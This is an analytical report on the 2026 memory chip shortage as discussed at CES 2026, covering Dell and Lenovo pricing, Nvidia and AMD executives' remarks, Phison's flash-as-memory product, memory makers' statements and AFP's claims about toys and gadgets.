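Engadget's *CES 2026 proved the PC industry is hosed this year* (2026) initially described Dell's XPS models as among the first products affected by the shortage. Prices had risen 24% for the XPS 14 and 19% for the XPS 16. On 12 January, Engadget updated the article with a Dell representative's explanation that the machines on sale were not the entry-level versions. Cheaper versions would follow in February for less than $2,000. Dell had not settled their prices but expected them to be close to the original ones.

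Dell had said much the same from the start, which suggests it was not an excuse thought up after bad press. Dell's *CES 2026* (2026), the launch text dated the day before the laptops went on sale, calls $2,049.99 and $2,199.99 "launch configuration" prices and promises versions "well under $2000" in February.

So the two pairs of prices belong to different machines, and the $400 gap between them does not measure the cost of memory. The planned entry-level models had 16 or 32 gigabytes of memory, depending on the processor, and a 512-gigabyte drive, according to Geek Culture's *CES 2026* (2026). A better processor, a bigger drive or more memory would each account for part of the difference. The gap is also probably too large for memory prices alone to explain. The full rise in the price of 32 gigabytes, from early 2025 to the end of the January forecast, is only about half the gap, and Dell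 presumably drew up its planned prices after much of that rise had taken place.

Dell did not fully explain why it launched the laptops without their cheapest versions or why it changed the figures so late. A plausible reason is that it expected its costs to jump, so it held back the models with the thinnest margins and kept their prices open for another month, but Dell never confirmed this.

There is much better evidence, unrelated to the XPS, that Dell raised PC prices during CES because of memory. Dell (2026) told investors on 26 February that its PC business had tens of thousands of open quotes, or prices offered to customers who had not yet ordered, and that it "changed them all on January 6", the day the XPS laptops went on sale. Clarke attributed the change to higher component costs. He said Dell had deliberately delayed it because lower prices were winning customers from its rivals.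 The delay helped cut the PC unit's operating margin from 6% in the quarter to October to 4.7% in the quarter to January, although Clarke also blamed competitive bids for large orders.

Clarke's account is hard to reconcile with the increase of 17 December, which he did not mention. Perhaps that increase applied only to new quotes, and customers who already had one kept the old price until January. Or Dell's sales staff may have offset much of it with discounts. Either would explain why he dated the real change to 6 January.

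### Who answered questions about memory

Engadget's reporter wrote that every PC maker he asked about memory before the show, including Dell and Acer, refused to comment. He found it notable that anyone at AMD, which makes processors, would talk about it.

At Dell's press conference before CES, Clarke brought up "a memory shortage that is pretty significant", as CRN's *Dell Revives XPS Brand, Says Dell Pro Is ‘Here To Stay’* reported. He listed it last among the industry's troubles, after slow Windows upgrades, tariffs, a slow change of processors and AI's failure to make people want new PCs. PC Gamer's *Dell's CES 2026 chat was the most pleasingly un-AI briefing I've had* (2026) has the same remark. Dell also told the technology site Gizmodo that it would adjust its prices depending on what happened. The company would not say how the shortage would affect the price of a particular PC.

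Steve Long, who runs the commercial side of Lenovo's device business, confirmed in an interview at the show that Lenovo had signed long-term agreements in late September and October to cover the memory it expected to need in 2026 (Gizmodo, *What Happens When PC Memory Prices Are Too Much to Handle?*, 2026). He would not say whether Samsung was the main supplier. He said Lenovo's suppliers were charging it more despite the agreements, and Gizmodo took Lenovo to mean that its own prices might have to rise.

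Lenovo's two messages are compatible if its agreements guaranteed the quantity of memory but left some or all of the price open. Samsung's phone division had a similar arrangement with Samsung's chip division. "Enough memory for all of 2026" would then mean that Lenovo could keep its factories running, though a ThinkPad might not cost the same in December as in January.

Other companies simply launched their products. Acer introduced new Aspire, Predator and Swift laptops, and *CES 2026* (Lee and Kuo, 2026) describes PC brands as aggressively promoting new models in the hope of regaining momentum.

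Many of those models apparently had no published price. AllMind AI's *PC prices were a mystery at CES 2026* (2026), an automated summary of a report by the magazine PCWorld, describes PC makers as reluctant to publish recommended prices at the show because memory and SSD costs were so volatile. The summary does not count the PCs or name the companies, so it does not show how common this was, or how much more common than at an ordinary CES, where companies often announce products months before they sell them. It also gives two other reasons for caution, the dollar's fall of about 9% in 2025 and an approaching US Supreme Court ruling on tariffs. Because of these, a PC maker that imports its laptops into the United States would have hesitated over its prices in January 2026 even if memory prices had not risen.

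According to the same summary, IDC expected PC prices to rise by about 20% in 2026. In IDC's December scenarios, average selling prices rose by only 3–8%. The higher figure may refer to list prices and the lower one to what people pay after some switch to cheaper models, but the 20% figure is weak evidence because it is second-hand and lacks context.

### Four choices, none of them good

PC makers could pay more for memory, put less in each machine, delay products or price announcements, or use up stock they had bought earlier. Most combined several of these.

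With margins of about 5%, PC makers could not absorb much of the higher cost of memory. But customers could refuse to pay more, especially for cheaper PCs, where Lores said demand usually suffers most when memory is expensive. At the end of December, TrendForce expected notebook shipments to fall by 5.4% in 2026, to about 173 million, or by as much as 10.1% if memory prices did not ease by the second quarter and brands could not pass on the full cost. Existing contracts also delayed price rises. Clarke said Dell would honour its contracts, and Lores said HP would raise prices as soon as its contracts allowed. For new business, Dell made its quotes valid for shorter periods.

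Clarke told investors in November that PC makers had fitted less memory in earlier shortages and probably would again, mostly in cheaper machines. TechRadar's *PC sales set for a 2026 downturn* (2026) reported that the research firm Omdia also expected "leaner mid to low-tier configurations". At the prices in the table, a maker that cut a laptop's memory from 32 to 16 gigabytes would pay $145 to $149 for it after the January increase, less than the $187 it had paid for 32 gigabytes in November.

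Cutting memory from 16 to 8 gigabytes is much harder. It would save a maker about $75, but the machine would fall below Microsoft's minimum for a Copilot+ PC and lose the label the maker had been using to sell it. Windows makes it hard to go below 8 gigabytes. Windows 11 officially needs only 4, but Warren notes that it does not run well on so little. He also quotes TrendForce's view that makers of budget notebooks could not cut memory quickly, because of the operating system and the processors they had to pair it with.

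The 16-gigabyte minimum was a particular problem for cheap AI laptops. The chip designer Qualcomm had been trying to bring the price of Copilot+ PCs down to about $600. Sixteen gigabytes of memory would make up about 16% of that price based on the November memory price, and about a quarter based on the January forecast. Warren expected the laptops to become more expensive instead.

Memory makers limited PC makers' options further. Christopher Moore, a marketing vice-president at Micron, said in an interview cited by Gizmodo that offering many sizes, such as 12, 16 and 24 gigabytes, would reduce Micron's output. A PC maker might therefore be unable to cut a laptop's memory from 16 gigabytes to 12, even if its customers would accept that.

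Delaying a launch makes sense if memory prices are about to fall. AMD's David McAfee told reporters at the show that he expected them to settle within three to six months. If they kept rising, a maker that waited would pay more for the same parts. Waiting could also lose customers to competitors, because Intel's new laptop processors were arriving and many businesses were replacing their PCs after Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Dell avoided some of these risks by putting its new XPS laptops on sale in January and postponing only the versions whose prices it least wanted to commit to.

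Memory bought earlier protected PC makers best while it lasted. HP's stock would last until about the end of April. Lenovo's was 50% larger than usual, which would add only one month if it normally kept two months' supply (a hypothetical figure). For the rest of 2026, Lenovo depended on its contracts. PCs already in warehouses and shops also gave some protection, because their makers had built them with cheaper memory. Clarke said the industry had an unusually large number of these PCs, and gave this as one reason Dell raised its prices late.

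Apple is the clearest example of a company that had not yet changed its prices. Engadget noted that the 14-inch MacBook Pro still cost $1,599 after the show, which fits IDC's view that Apple had room to absorb higher memory costs.

### Why small builders were more exposed

All four choices are harder for a small company. It rarely has enough cash to buy months of memory in advance or large enough orders to win a long contract, so it pays close to the spot price. It also can't easily cover a loss on memory with profit from other parts of its business, whereas HP earned more than a third of its PC unit's gross profit from services and peripherals.

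IDC predicted that small firms assembling gaming PCs would "bear the greatest burden of the shortage", and that large makers could take customers from them by presenting their own ready-built PCs as better value. According to Warren, some assemblers had already begun selling PCs without memory, leaving buyers to find their own.

Framework, an American company whose laptops are easy to repair and upgrade, stopped selling memory modules on their own in November 2025 and then began raising the prices of its computers. In January it raised the prices of the Framework Desktop, according to Engadget's *Framework increases Desktop prices by up to $460 due to RAM crisis* (2026). Compared with the prices at the product's announcement, the 32-gigabyte and 64-gigabyte versions each cost $40 more, at $1,139 and $1,639, and the 128-gigabyte version cost $460 more, at $2,459.

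The increases are far from proportional to the amount of memory. By the estimate above, one quarter's rise would add more than $100 to the cost of 32 gigabytes. Framework's increase was $40, so it was probably either absorbing part of the cost or still using chips it had bought earlier. It kept the original prices for customers who had already ordered, and promised to lower the new ones when the market calmed down.

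The price of Framework's laptop memory appears to have risen somewhat more than the contract prices larger companies paid, though the comparison is rough. An 8-gigabyte module bought with a Laptop 13 cost $40 in September 2025 and $130 in mid-February, or 3.25 times as much, according to *DIY PC maker Framework has needed monthly price hikes*. Framework said it was pricing modules as close as it could to what it paid suppliers. By TrendForce's figures, contract prices rose 45–50% and then 90–95% over the same two quarters, to between 2.8 and 2.9 times their starting level.

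Framework paid more than the contract trend would suggest, but timing was probably its larger disadvantage. It had to raise a price nearly every month from November, while HP was still building PCs from existing stock and expected almost no effect until May.

Other small companies had less warning. OneXPlayer, which makes handheld gaming PCs, added $200 to the price of its newest high-end model just before it went on sale in late 2025, according to Gizmodo. Geerling (2025) reported in *The RAM Shortage Comes for Us All* that two small hardware vendors, Libre Computer and Mono, were seeing memory prices double, triple or worse, although neither was buying the latest kind of memory.

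Gizmodo asked Long what would happen to companies without Lenovo's advantages. He said that, from Lenovo's standpoint, it "wouldn't mind" some consolidation.

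## What Nvidia, AMD and other chip suppliers said

Nvidia and AMD design the AI processors whose buyers were taking so much memory, and they also supply the chips for gamers' graphics cards, which were getting more expensive as a result. On 6 January, the day after both companies' keynotes, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and David McAfee, who runs AMD's PC processor and graphics card business, each took questions from reporters. They were much more willing to discuss memory than the PC makers had been.

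### Huang's answer about gamers

During Huang's 90-minute session, a reporter from GamesBeat, a games news site, told him that demand for AI was making game machines more expensive and asked whether he worried that gamers would resent AI for it. The reporter also asked whether Huang wished he had bought a DRAM factory.

Huang answered only the second question, as the reporter pointed out in GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang hopes AI will help gaming* (2026). He said Nvidia was "one of the largest purchasers of memory, direct purchasing, in the world". It bought HBM for its AI processors, GDDR for graphics cards and LPDDR5 for the ordinary processors that work alongside the AI ones. It planned its purchases with every memory maker well in advance. He concluded that "the world is going to need more fabs", because AI data centres were going to be "gigantic".

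TrendForce's *Memory Crunch Won’t Hit NVIDIA* (2026), a news summary published the next day, reports that he said Nvidia was not one of the world's largest memory buyers, citing the Korean newspaper Hankyung. GamesBeat's quotation clearly contradicts this, and DIGITIMES, a Taiwanese technology newspaper, also reported that he ranked Nvidia among the largest. The Korean version is probably a mistranslation.

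Most chip designers don't buy much memory because their customers buy it separately, but Nvidia has to buy HBM because it goes into the same package as the processor. *NVIDIA Reveals Why the Company Is “Immune” to Memory Shortages* (Zuhair, 2026) reports that Nvidia told financial analysts at a separate session that it had paid suppliers in advance so that they could expand. A memory maker that has built a production line with Nvidia's money will presumably supply Nvidia from it first, and a toy company or small PC builder cannot fund a supplier's expansion in this way.

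Huang also said that Nvidia was the only user of HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and that he expected no one else to use it "for some time". AMD had shown its own HBM4 system, Helios, the day before. Helios was not yet on sale, so Nvidia was still the only user in January, but that would change when AMD started shipping it.

Huang came closest to answering the question about resentment when another journalist brought up gaming. He said that gaming graphics cards had made modern AI possible, and that AI had in turn given gamers DLSS, Nvidia's software that draws part of each image and uses an AI model to fill in the rest. That may be a fair account of what gamers have gained from AI, but it doesn't cover what they were now paying for memory.

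### Why AI servers need storage too

During the show Huang also called storage "a completely unserved market today", TrendForce reported, citing Bloomberg. He was talking about storage for one kind of data that AI servers produce in huge amounts while answering users.

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and its choice of each token depends on everything earlier in the conversation. Reprocessing the whole conversation for every new token would be very slow, so the server saves two sets of numbers, called keys and values, for each token it has already processed in every layer of the model. These make up the key-value cache, which Huang called context memory. The cache grows as the conversation gets longer, and a server may be handling thousands of conversations at once.

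A model with 80 layers that saves 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer would use about 0.33 megabytes per token. A conversation of 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel, would take 33 gigabytes. Nvidia's new Rubin processor has 288 gigabytes of HBM, which nine such conversations would more than fill, even without counting the model itself.

When a user stops to read an answer, the server can delete the cache and recompute it later, or move it to cheaper storage. At CES, Nvidia announced a storage system for these caches, the Inference Context Memory Storage Platform, which lets many servers share and reuse them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*. TrendForce took Huang's remarks as a sign of continuing strong demand for NAND flash. This demand helps explain why flash was scarce as well as DRAM.

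Huang expected the need to keep growing quickly. In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang discusses the economics of inference, power delivery, and more* (2026), he said that models are growing tenfold every year and that the number of tokens they generate is growing fivefold. He gave no source for either figure, and Nvidia sells more hardware if its customers believe them.

### One AI rack and the laptops it could supply

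One AI customer can take a large amount of memory, because each of the racks that Nvidia and AMD announced that week can hold tens of terabytes. A rack is a cabinet of servers that works as a single machine. According to the companies' specifications, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 has 72 AI processors that share 20.7 terabytes of HBM4, and 36 ordinary processors with up to 54 terabytes of LPDDR5X. AMD's Helios has 72 AI processors and up to 31 terabytes of HBM4.

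A Vera Rubin rack has 74.7 terabytes of memory, as much as about 4,670 laptops with 16 gigabytes each (74,700 ÷ 16). The last column of the table gives the comparison in wafers instead of bits, using Micron's three-to-one ratio for HBM.

| Memory in one rack | Terabytes | 16 GB laptops with the same memory | 16 GB laptops from the same wafers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin, LPDDR5X | 54 | 3,375 | 3,375 |
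| Vera Rubin, HBM4 | 20.7 | 1,294 | 3,881 |
| Vera Rubin, total | 74.7 | 4,669 | 7,256 |
| Helios, HBM4 only | 31 | 1,938 | 5,813 |

The Helios row leaves out the memory attached to the rack's ordinary processors, so the table doesn't show that Helios needs less memory than Vera Rubin. The wafer figures are probably too low, because Micron gave its ratio for HBM3E and expected the ratio to rise with later generations.

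Nearly three-quarters of the memory in a Vera Rubin rack is LPDDR5X, the type used in phones and thin laptops. According to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*, the rack has 2.5 times as much LPDDR5X as the Blackwell rack it replaces, but only 50% more HBM. Nvidia's demand was therefore growing fastest for the type of memory that Samsung's phone division and Lenovo needed.

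Nvidia estimates that a 100-megawatt data centre would hold 40,000 Rubin processors and up to 42,000 terabytes of memory of both kinds. That is enough for about 2.6 million 16-gigabyte laptops, or 1.5% of the notebooks that TrendForce expected the industry to ship in 2026.

Buyers of these machines can also absorb memory price rises more easily than laptop makers can. Huang said that a current Blackwell rack costs about $3 million. According to CRN Asia's comparison, it holds about 21.6 terabytes of LPDDR5X. At the phone-memory price of late November, that would cost roughly $126,000, or 4% of the price of the rack. A 60% rise in the memory price would add about $76,000, or 2.5%, to the cost of the rack. The same rise would add 9–11% to the cost of a typical PC, if HP's figures are representative. Nvidia may pay a different price for its LPDDR5X, and it also has to buy HBM, but a data centre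 can still outbid a PC maker for the same chips.

### McAfee expected PC owners to upgrade one part at a time

McAfee told reporters he had bet that the first question would be about memory, and it was. Tom's Hardware's *AMD CES 2026 gaming trends press Q&A roundtable transcript* (2026) identifies the speaker only as "AMD Representative", but Engadget, whose reporter was in the room, attributes the same words to McAfee.

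He said that "no product that has memory in it" was immune, because the same few companies make HBM, DDR and GDDR in factories with limited capacity. When a reporter asked whether graphics memory was at all protected, he said it was not.

McAfee expected prices to settle within three to six months. The transcript contains at least part of an explanation, though Engadget wrote that he didn't give one. He said that after some very large memory deals became public, other big customers rushed to secure their own supply, which caused much of the volatility of the previous two months. Such a rush should end once those customers have bought what they need.

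But he was predicting that prices would stabilize, not that they would fall. In the same answer he called it "a given" that memory would become more expensive in every kind of machine. A PC maker that delayed a laptop because of his forecast could have found prices steady by the summer but still higher than in January. When a reporter asked how long the cycle would last, he said the memory makers would know better. By June he thought a return to normal prices would take about two years, according to Club386's *AMD says DDR5 RAM prices may need two years* (2026).

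In the meantime, he expected people to replace single parts instead of whole PCs. Shops had told AMD that more customers were buying a processor without a motherboard, the main circuit board it plugs into. These customers must already have a motherboard, and almost certainly have memory too.

AMD's desktop processors in recent years have used either the older AM4 socket, which works with DDR4 memory, or the newer AM5 socket, which needs DDR5. McAfee said that many gamers who share data with AMD still used AM4 processors such as the Ryzen 5 2600. They can switch to a much faster Ryzen 5000-series processor and keep the same motherboard and memory. Moving to AM5 means buying a processor, a motherboard and DDR5, and a 64-gigabyte DDR5 kit alone cost around $800 in December.

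AM4 still accounted for 30–40% of the company's sales, McAfee said. In North America, at least 80–90% of the market had moved to AM5, but even there AM4 had gained a little since December.

He gave the steadier price of DDR4 as one reason, though the spot price of the benchmark DDR4 chip still rose 17% between 30 December and 14 January. The main saving goes to people who already own DDR4, because anyone building an AM4 PC from scratch still has to buy memory in a shortage.

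One reporter pointed out that the two AM4 chips gamers most wanted, the 5800X3D and 5700X3D, were no longer available. McAfee said AMD was "very actively working on" bringing older products back, but he did not name a model or give a date. Tom's Hardware took him to mean chips from the 5000 series (*AMD Ryzen chief teases return of older Zen 3 chips*, 2026).

For people who did need new memory, he suggested processors from AMD's X3D range. These have a large cache, which is very fast memory inside the processor, so they lose little speed with cheaper, slower modules. He also said that many popular games run nearly as well with one memory module as with two, but he did not go as far as recommending a single module. All of this advice would help AMD sell processors, but it is sensible for someone with an old PC and a limited budget.

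Roach (2026) reports in *Senior AMD executive suggests consumers buy cheap CPUs* that Rahul Tikoo, another senior AMD executive, did not expect the DRAM shortage to have a major impact on the company's business. AMD sells its PC processors without memory, so the extra cost falls on whoever buys the modules. AMD would still lose sales if expensive memory led people to buy fewer PCs.

### Graphics cards in January

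Nvidia announced no new graphics cards at CES for the first time in five years. Many people had expected a "Super" version of its RTX 50 series, and Tom's Hardware's *For the first time in 5 years, Nvidia will not announce any* suggested that the DRAM shortage might have derailed it. Graphics cards come with their memory soldered on, so neither the maker nor the buyer can put off paying for it. Nvidia had never confirmed a Super version, however, so it is unclear whether the shortage delayed one.

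Some shops were charging $4,000 for the RTX 5090, Nvidia's fastest gaming card, according to Tom's Hardware's *CEO Jensen Huang says Nvidia could potentially resurrect old GPUs* (2026). At Huang's press session, the site's Paul Alcorn asked whether Nvidia could ease prices by making more of its older graphics processors, which are made on older factory lines, or more cards with less memory.

"Yeah, possibly," Huang replied. He then suggested a different idea, bringing Nvidia's latest AI features to older graphics processors. He said it would take "a fair amount of engineering", promised to look into it and added, "It's a good idea." GamesBeat leaves out "Yeah, possibly", which was his only answer to Alcorn's question. Huang did not commit Nvidia to either idea. The new features might not help much, because the latest version of DLSS already slowed older cards significantly, according to Tom's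 Hardware.

Reviving an old graphics card might not save memory. The rumours at the time were about the RTX 3060, whose best-known version has 12 gigabytes of memory, while the newer RTX 5060 has 8. The RTX 3060 uses an older type of GDDR, so it would not compete for exactly the same chips, but the same companies make both types.

Ben Berraondo, who runs public relations for Nvidia's GeForce gaming brand, told The Verge that demand for memory was at record levels and that "this does mean supply will be tight" (quoted in Parekh, *AI*). He also said Nvidia had made no major changes in how it managed memory with its customers, the companies that build the finished cards.

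On 15 January, after reports that Nvidia was discontinuing the RTX 5070 Ti, the company said that "memory supply is constrained" but that it was still shipping every GeForce model (Tom's Guide, *'Demand for GeForce RTX GPUs is strong'*, 2026). Nine days earlier, Huang had told reporters that Nvidia had long been planning its GDDR purchases with suppliers. This planning may have got Nvidia more memory than its competitors, but evidently not enough for all its gaming cards.

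Nvidia could keep shipping every model while supplying fewer of each. TweakTown's *NVIDIA has reportedly cut GeForce RTX GPU supply by up to 20%* (2026) relayed an insider's claim that Nvidia had already cut supply of the RTX 50 series by 15–20%. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Pivots to 8GB RTX 5060 amid Memory Crunch* (2026) cited reports that Nvidia was making more cards with 8 gigabytes of memory and far fewer with 16. Both reports came from unnamed sources, but the second makes sense because the memory for one 16-gigabyte card is enough for two 8-gigabyte ones. It also has some support from Asus, which builds cards with Nvidia's chips. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Reportedly Shifted 75% Of GPU Supply*, Asus said that a lack of memory had temporarily reduced output of two models, but that it had not retired either.

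AMD's McAfee told TweakTown at the show that he expected no shortage of Radeon graphics cards in 2026 (*AMD responds to concerns that there will be a Radeon GPU shortage* (2026)). He would not promise that prices would stay flat. At the roundtable he had said only that AMD would try to keep Radeon cards as competitive on price and performance as they were at launch. AMD could do that and still raise prices if Nvidia's went up too.

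### Two ways to manage with less

Wired's *The Daring Attempt to End the Memory Shortage Crisis* (2026) describes two companies its reporter met at CES that thought they had a way out of the shortage. Few others were so hopeful. An unnamed spokesperson for a small PC maker told the reporter, "We're waiting for the AI bubble to pop." Dell's Jeff Clarke had told the same reporter in December that this was "the worst shortage I've ever seen", a stronger statement than he had made to investors.

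Phison, a Taiwanese company, designs the controller chips that manage the flash in SSDs. Its aiDAPTIV product combines software with a special SSD so that a PC can use flash as extra working memory for AI tasks. It moves data the AI model isn't currently using to the SSD, which frees DRAM for data in use, according to KitGuru (2026). At CES, Phison extended aiDAPTIV to laptops without a separate graphics card.

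PC Perspective reported that in Phison's own tests, a model with 120 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) ran with 32 gigabytes of DRAM instead of 96. A rough calculation suggests that this is possible, but only for some models. At half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 60 gigabytes. A laptop with 32 gigabytes of DRAM might hold half of the model there and would have to keep the other 30 gigabytes on the SSD. A fast SSD reads about 14 gigabytes a second, so if the model used all its parameters for every token, fetching those 30 gigabytes would take more than two seconds per token.

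Phison tested a "mixture of experts", a model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token. If a token needs 5% of the parameters, or 3 gigabytes, and half of these are on the SSD, fetching that half takes about a tenth of a second. The laptop could then write about nine tokens a second, fast enough to read along with. Phison's result is believable for this kind of model but would be much harder to match with one that uses all its parameters for each token.

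Phison also said that AI models ran up to ten times faster with aiDAPTIV than on PCs without Phison's technology, according to 3DTested's *Phison demos 10X faster AI inference on consumer PCs* (2026). A PC that is short of memory can be extremely slow, so a tenfold speedup doesn't mean that flash performs as well as enough DRAM.

Phison's chief executive, Pua Khein-Seng, told Wired that laptop makers could cut DRAM from 32 gigabytes to 16 without making their PCs any less capable. That claim is too broad, because aiDAPTIV helps with AI tasks but not with editing video or keeping 60 browser tabs open. For most buyers, it wouldn't make up for the lost memory.

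Flash was scarce too, but it was still far cheaper per gigabyte than DRAM. Its spot price had risen about fivefold since September, and Samsung had announced in November that it would switch some of its flash production to DRAM, according to Contrary Research's *Is the Memory Shortage Intentional?*. At the mid-January spot price of $15.05 for a 64-gigabyte chip, 100 gigabytes of flash cost about $24, while 16 gigabytes of laptop DRAM had cost about $93 even in November. Phison's special SSD would cost more than the bare chips, but a PC maker could probably still save money on each laptop. The flash shortage would matter more if many PC makers adopted the idea at once and had to compete with data centres for the chips. At least five PC brands had reportedly signed up, and Phison planned to help them secure supplies, according to DIGITIMES.

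Ventiva, the other company, makes a fanless cooling system for laptops. It electrically charges air to move it silently over the hot parts. Without fans, a laptop has room for more memory chips, closer to the processor. Ventiva's chief executive, Carl Schlachte, argued that the distance between memory and processor limits what a laptop can do with AI.

Laptop makers were short of chips, not space, and a laptop with room for more chips would need more of them. So even if Schlachte is right about laptop design, Ventiva's case for easing the shortage is indirect. If laptops could run most of the AI that people use, fewer requests would go to data centres, and businesses such as banks would buy powerful laptops to keep their data private. Memory makers would then have a reason to shift from HBM back to ordinary DRAM, which Schlachte noted is easier to make.

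For this to work, laptop makers, Intel, AMD and the memory makers would all have to change their plans, and customers would have to want AI on their laptops enough to pay for it. Clarke had just listed AI's failure to make people want new PCs among the industry's troubles. Even if memory makers returned to ordinary DRAM, laptop makers might not get it, because data centre operators want it too and can pay more.

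### What the memory makers said

Huang's solution to the shortage was more factories, which the memory makers would have to build. In an interview that the technology site Wccftech published during the show, Micron marketing executive Christopher Moore said the company's first new factory in Idaho would open in mid-2027, about six months earlier than planned. He expected no "meaningful output" until 2028 because customers would first have to test and approve its chips.

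In *Micron Exclusive*, Zuhair also asked Moore about the anger over the closure of Crucial. Moore said Micron was still trying to help consumers, but "through different channels". It sells memory to companies such as Dell and Asus, which put it in the devices people buy. He said data centres had grown from 30–35% of the memory market to 50–60%, and that the shortage affected the whole industry, not just Micron.

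His defence is accurate but incomplete. Closing Crucial did not take Micron's chips out of laptops and phones, but in its latest quarter Micron supplied phone and PC makers with less memory than in the previous quarter, at higher prices. The "different channels" also did not help people who had bought Crucial modules to upgrade their own PCs. HotHardware's *Micron Defends AI Pivot And Rejects Claim It Abandoned Consumer Market* found his defence hard to reconcile with the reason Micron gave in December for closing Crucial, which was to improve supply to larger customers.

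Wccftech also asked Moore about Chinese memory makers, after reports that HP might use chips from CXMT, the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker. He said he welcomed competition from any region. PC makers that could not get enough memory from the three largest suppliers could hope for relief from CXMT sooner than from a factory in Idaho.

SK Hynix said even less publicly. It exhibited only in a showroom for customers, where it displayed a 16-layer, 48-gigabyte HBM4 stack, flash for AI data centres and LPDDR6, the next generation of low-power memory for devices that run AI themselves. Its chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, met about 25 customers and partners during the week to discuss HBM and other AI memory. The company's long account of his visit (SK hynix, 2026) does not mention the shortage of memory for consumer devices. On 5 January, he and other executives met Nvidia representatives straight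 after Huang's speech. When reporters asked Kwak why he had come to Las Vegas, he replied, "I came for a meeting," according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix Unveils HBM4 16-Layer 48GB for the First Time* (2026).

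## Toys, game consoles and cars: what was said and by whom

Glenn Chapman and Thomas Urbain began their 9 January AFP report from Las Vegas by saying that devices "from toys to cars" were getting smarter while gadget makers struggled to find enough memory for them. They quoted no toy companies or carmakers, though a reader could easily conclude from the opening that such companies had complained about the shortage at CES.

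### Who AFP quoted

The version in SpaceDaily quotes or paraphrases four people. Larry O'Connor founded and runs Other World Computing, which sells memory, drives and accessories, mostly to Mac owners. Michal Siwinski works for Arteris, which designs the connections that carry data between parts of a chip. Avi Greengart is an analyst at the research firm Techsponential. Jochen Hanebeck is chief executive of Infineon, a German company whose chips control electric power.

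None of the four makes toys, game consoles or cars. Infineon sells many chips to carmakers, but Hanebeck spoke to AFP about AI. O'Connor is the closest to a gadget maker, and he had direct knowledge of prices. He said computers, drives and memory cards already cost consumers more.

The longer version in The Star adds a fifth speaker, Sangyeun Cho, who runs Samsung's US chip business. He said, "Everybody is screaming for more supply," and added that demand from AI was still growing. Cho presumably knew what his customers were asking for, but he named none of them, and Samsung, like Micron, gains from talk of scarcity.

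### A robot dog with less memory

Siwinski told AFP that gadget makers were paying a premium for memory, redesigning their products or giving up some features. His example was a robot dog that might "sniff around and roll over" but could not "bark a serenade" because it lacked the memory.

Taken literally, the example doesn't work. A one-minute recording of a song takes up about one megabyte at ordinary MP3 quality, so the 64-gigabyte flash chip that cost about $14 in the week of CES could hold more than 60,000 such recordings. The example makes more sense if the dog has to make up a song or hold a conversation, because it then needs an AI model in its working memory.

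Suppose such a dog needs one gigabyte of DRAM and a small company buys the chip on the spot market. The chip would have cost $5.95 in September and $25.41 in the week of CES. At the higher price, each dog costs about $19 more to make, which could be most of the profit on an $80 toy. The company could redesign the dog to use a smaller model, or run the model on the owner's phone or in a data centre, whose operator would charge for each song. Dropping the singing would save the full $25 but make the toy less interesting.

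Siwinski's dog was a hypothetical example, and he didn't name any company that had cut a feature. His customers design chips, so he may well have heard about redesigns before the public did.

O'Connor said the shortage was already making engineers write tighter code, which needs less memory to do the same job. "These aren't bad things; they should have already happened," he said, and complained that software had become "very bloated" over the past 20 years.

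When memory is cheap, wasteful software can be a sensible choice. Suppose a company can spend $500,000 (an invented figure) on engineers to reduce the memory in its gadget by one gigabyte. It has to sell about 84,000 gadgets to recover the money at September's spot price, but fewer than 20,000 at the price in the week of CES, so the work becomes worthwhile for much smaller companies.

O'Connor's argument is weaker for the AI features that many exhibitors were adding. An AI model's parameters take up most of the memory it needs, and more efficient code does not reduce their number. A company can save memory by storing each parameter less precisely or choosing a smaller model, but at some point this makes the answers worse instead of only cutting waste.

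### What Greengart heard in private

Greengart said he still heard the usual boast on the show floor that "our thing is the best and damn the RAM cost". But in the private suites where companies meet customers and suppliers, device makers, retailers and component manufacturers were telling him "a very different story".

AFP paraphrased that story in two ways. In The Star, companies would modify their products to keep prices in line with what consumers expected, while in SpaceDaily they would sacrifice features to keep memory costs down. The SpaceDaily version is the stronger claim, since a modification could be as harmless as a cheaper case. Neither version gives Greengart's own words. He also warned that companies could cut memory until a product worked badly, or pay so much for it that the product's price put people off.

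Greengart's account is second-hand, and he named no companies. But he was the only person in AFP's report who described what device makers were saying in private, and his account fits the PC makers' reluctance to discuss memory in public. If companies talked about memory only in private suites, the lack of public statements from toy and console makers doesn't mean they had enough of it.

### Hanebeck's worry about power chips

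Hanebeck was talking about a possible shortage of power chips, which are different from memory chips. A server needs them to convert its much higher supply voltage for AI processors, which run at about one volt and draw a very large current. He said power chips have "nothing to do" with DRAM. Fabs make them on different production lines, so the shift to HBM did not directly reduce their supply.

But Infineon's customers had seen what happened to memory and were asking about the company's capacity. Hanebeck saw "a good chance for a shortage". Customers who fear a shortage can help cause one by ordering more than they need, and AMD's David McAfee had described a similar rush for memory. They are also more willing to commit to large orders, which helps Infineon. By May 2026, however, S&P Global (2026) also listed power chips among the components under pressure from AI demand, which supports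 Hanebeck's warning.

### Toys and wearables

Companies at CES showed plenty of toys that need memory. About 60 companies showed AI companion toys, and more than 80% of those companies were Chinese, according to ARY News' *Chinese AI toys boom* (2026). One of them, the Shenzhen start-up Takway.AI, showed Sweekar, a palm-sized electronic pet that starts as an egg and physically grows. Dezeen reported that Lego showed a brick with electronics inside. S&P Global's analysts saw many "pricey robotic pets" on the show floor, according to its *Hands are hard, but robots give physical AI high five at CES* (2026).

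No toy or robot maker seems to have commented publicly on memory at the show. AFP's argument about toys therefore relies on Siwinski's hypothetical dog and the general point that smarter toys need more memory.

VTech, a large Hong Kong company that makes electronic learning toys and owns the LeapFrog brand, seems to have suffered little from the shortage up to March 2026. Its gross margin rose from 31.5% to 32.7% in the year to that month, mainly because its materials became cheaper. In May, VTech (2026) warned that demand from the AI industry was causing "serious shortages of certain electronic components". It expected its margin to fall over the following year because of "surging material costs".

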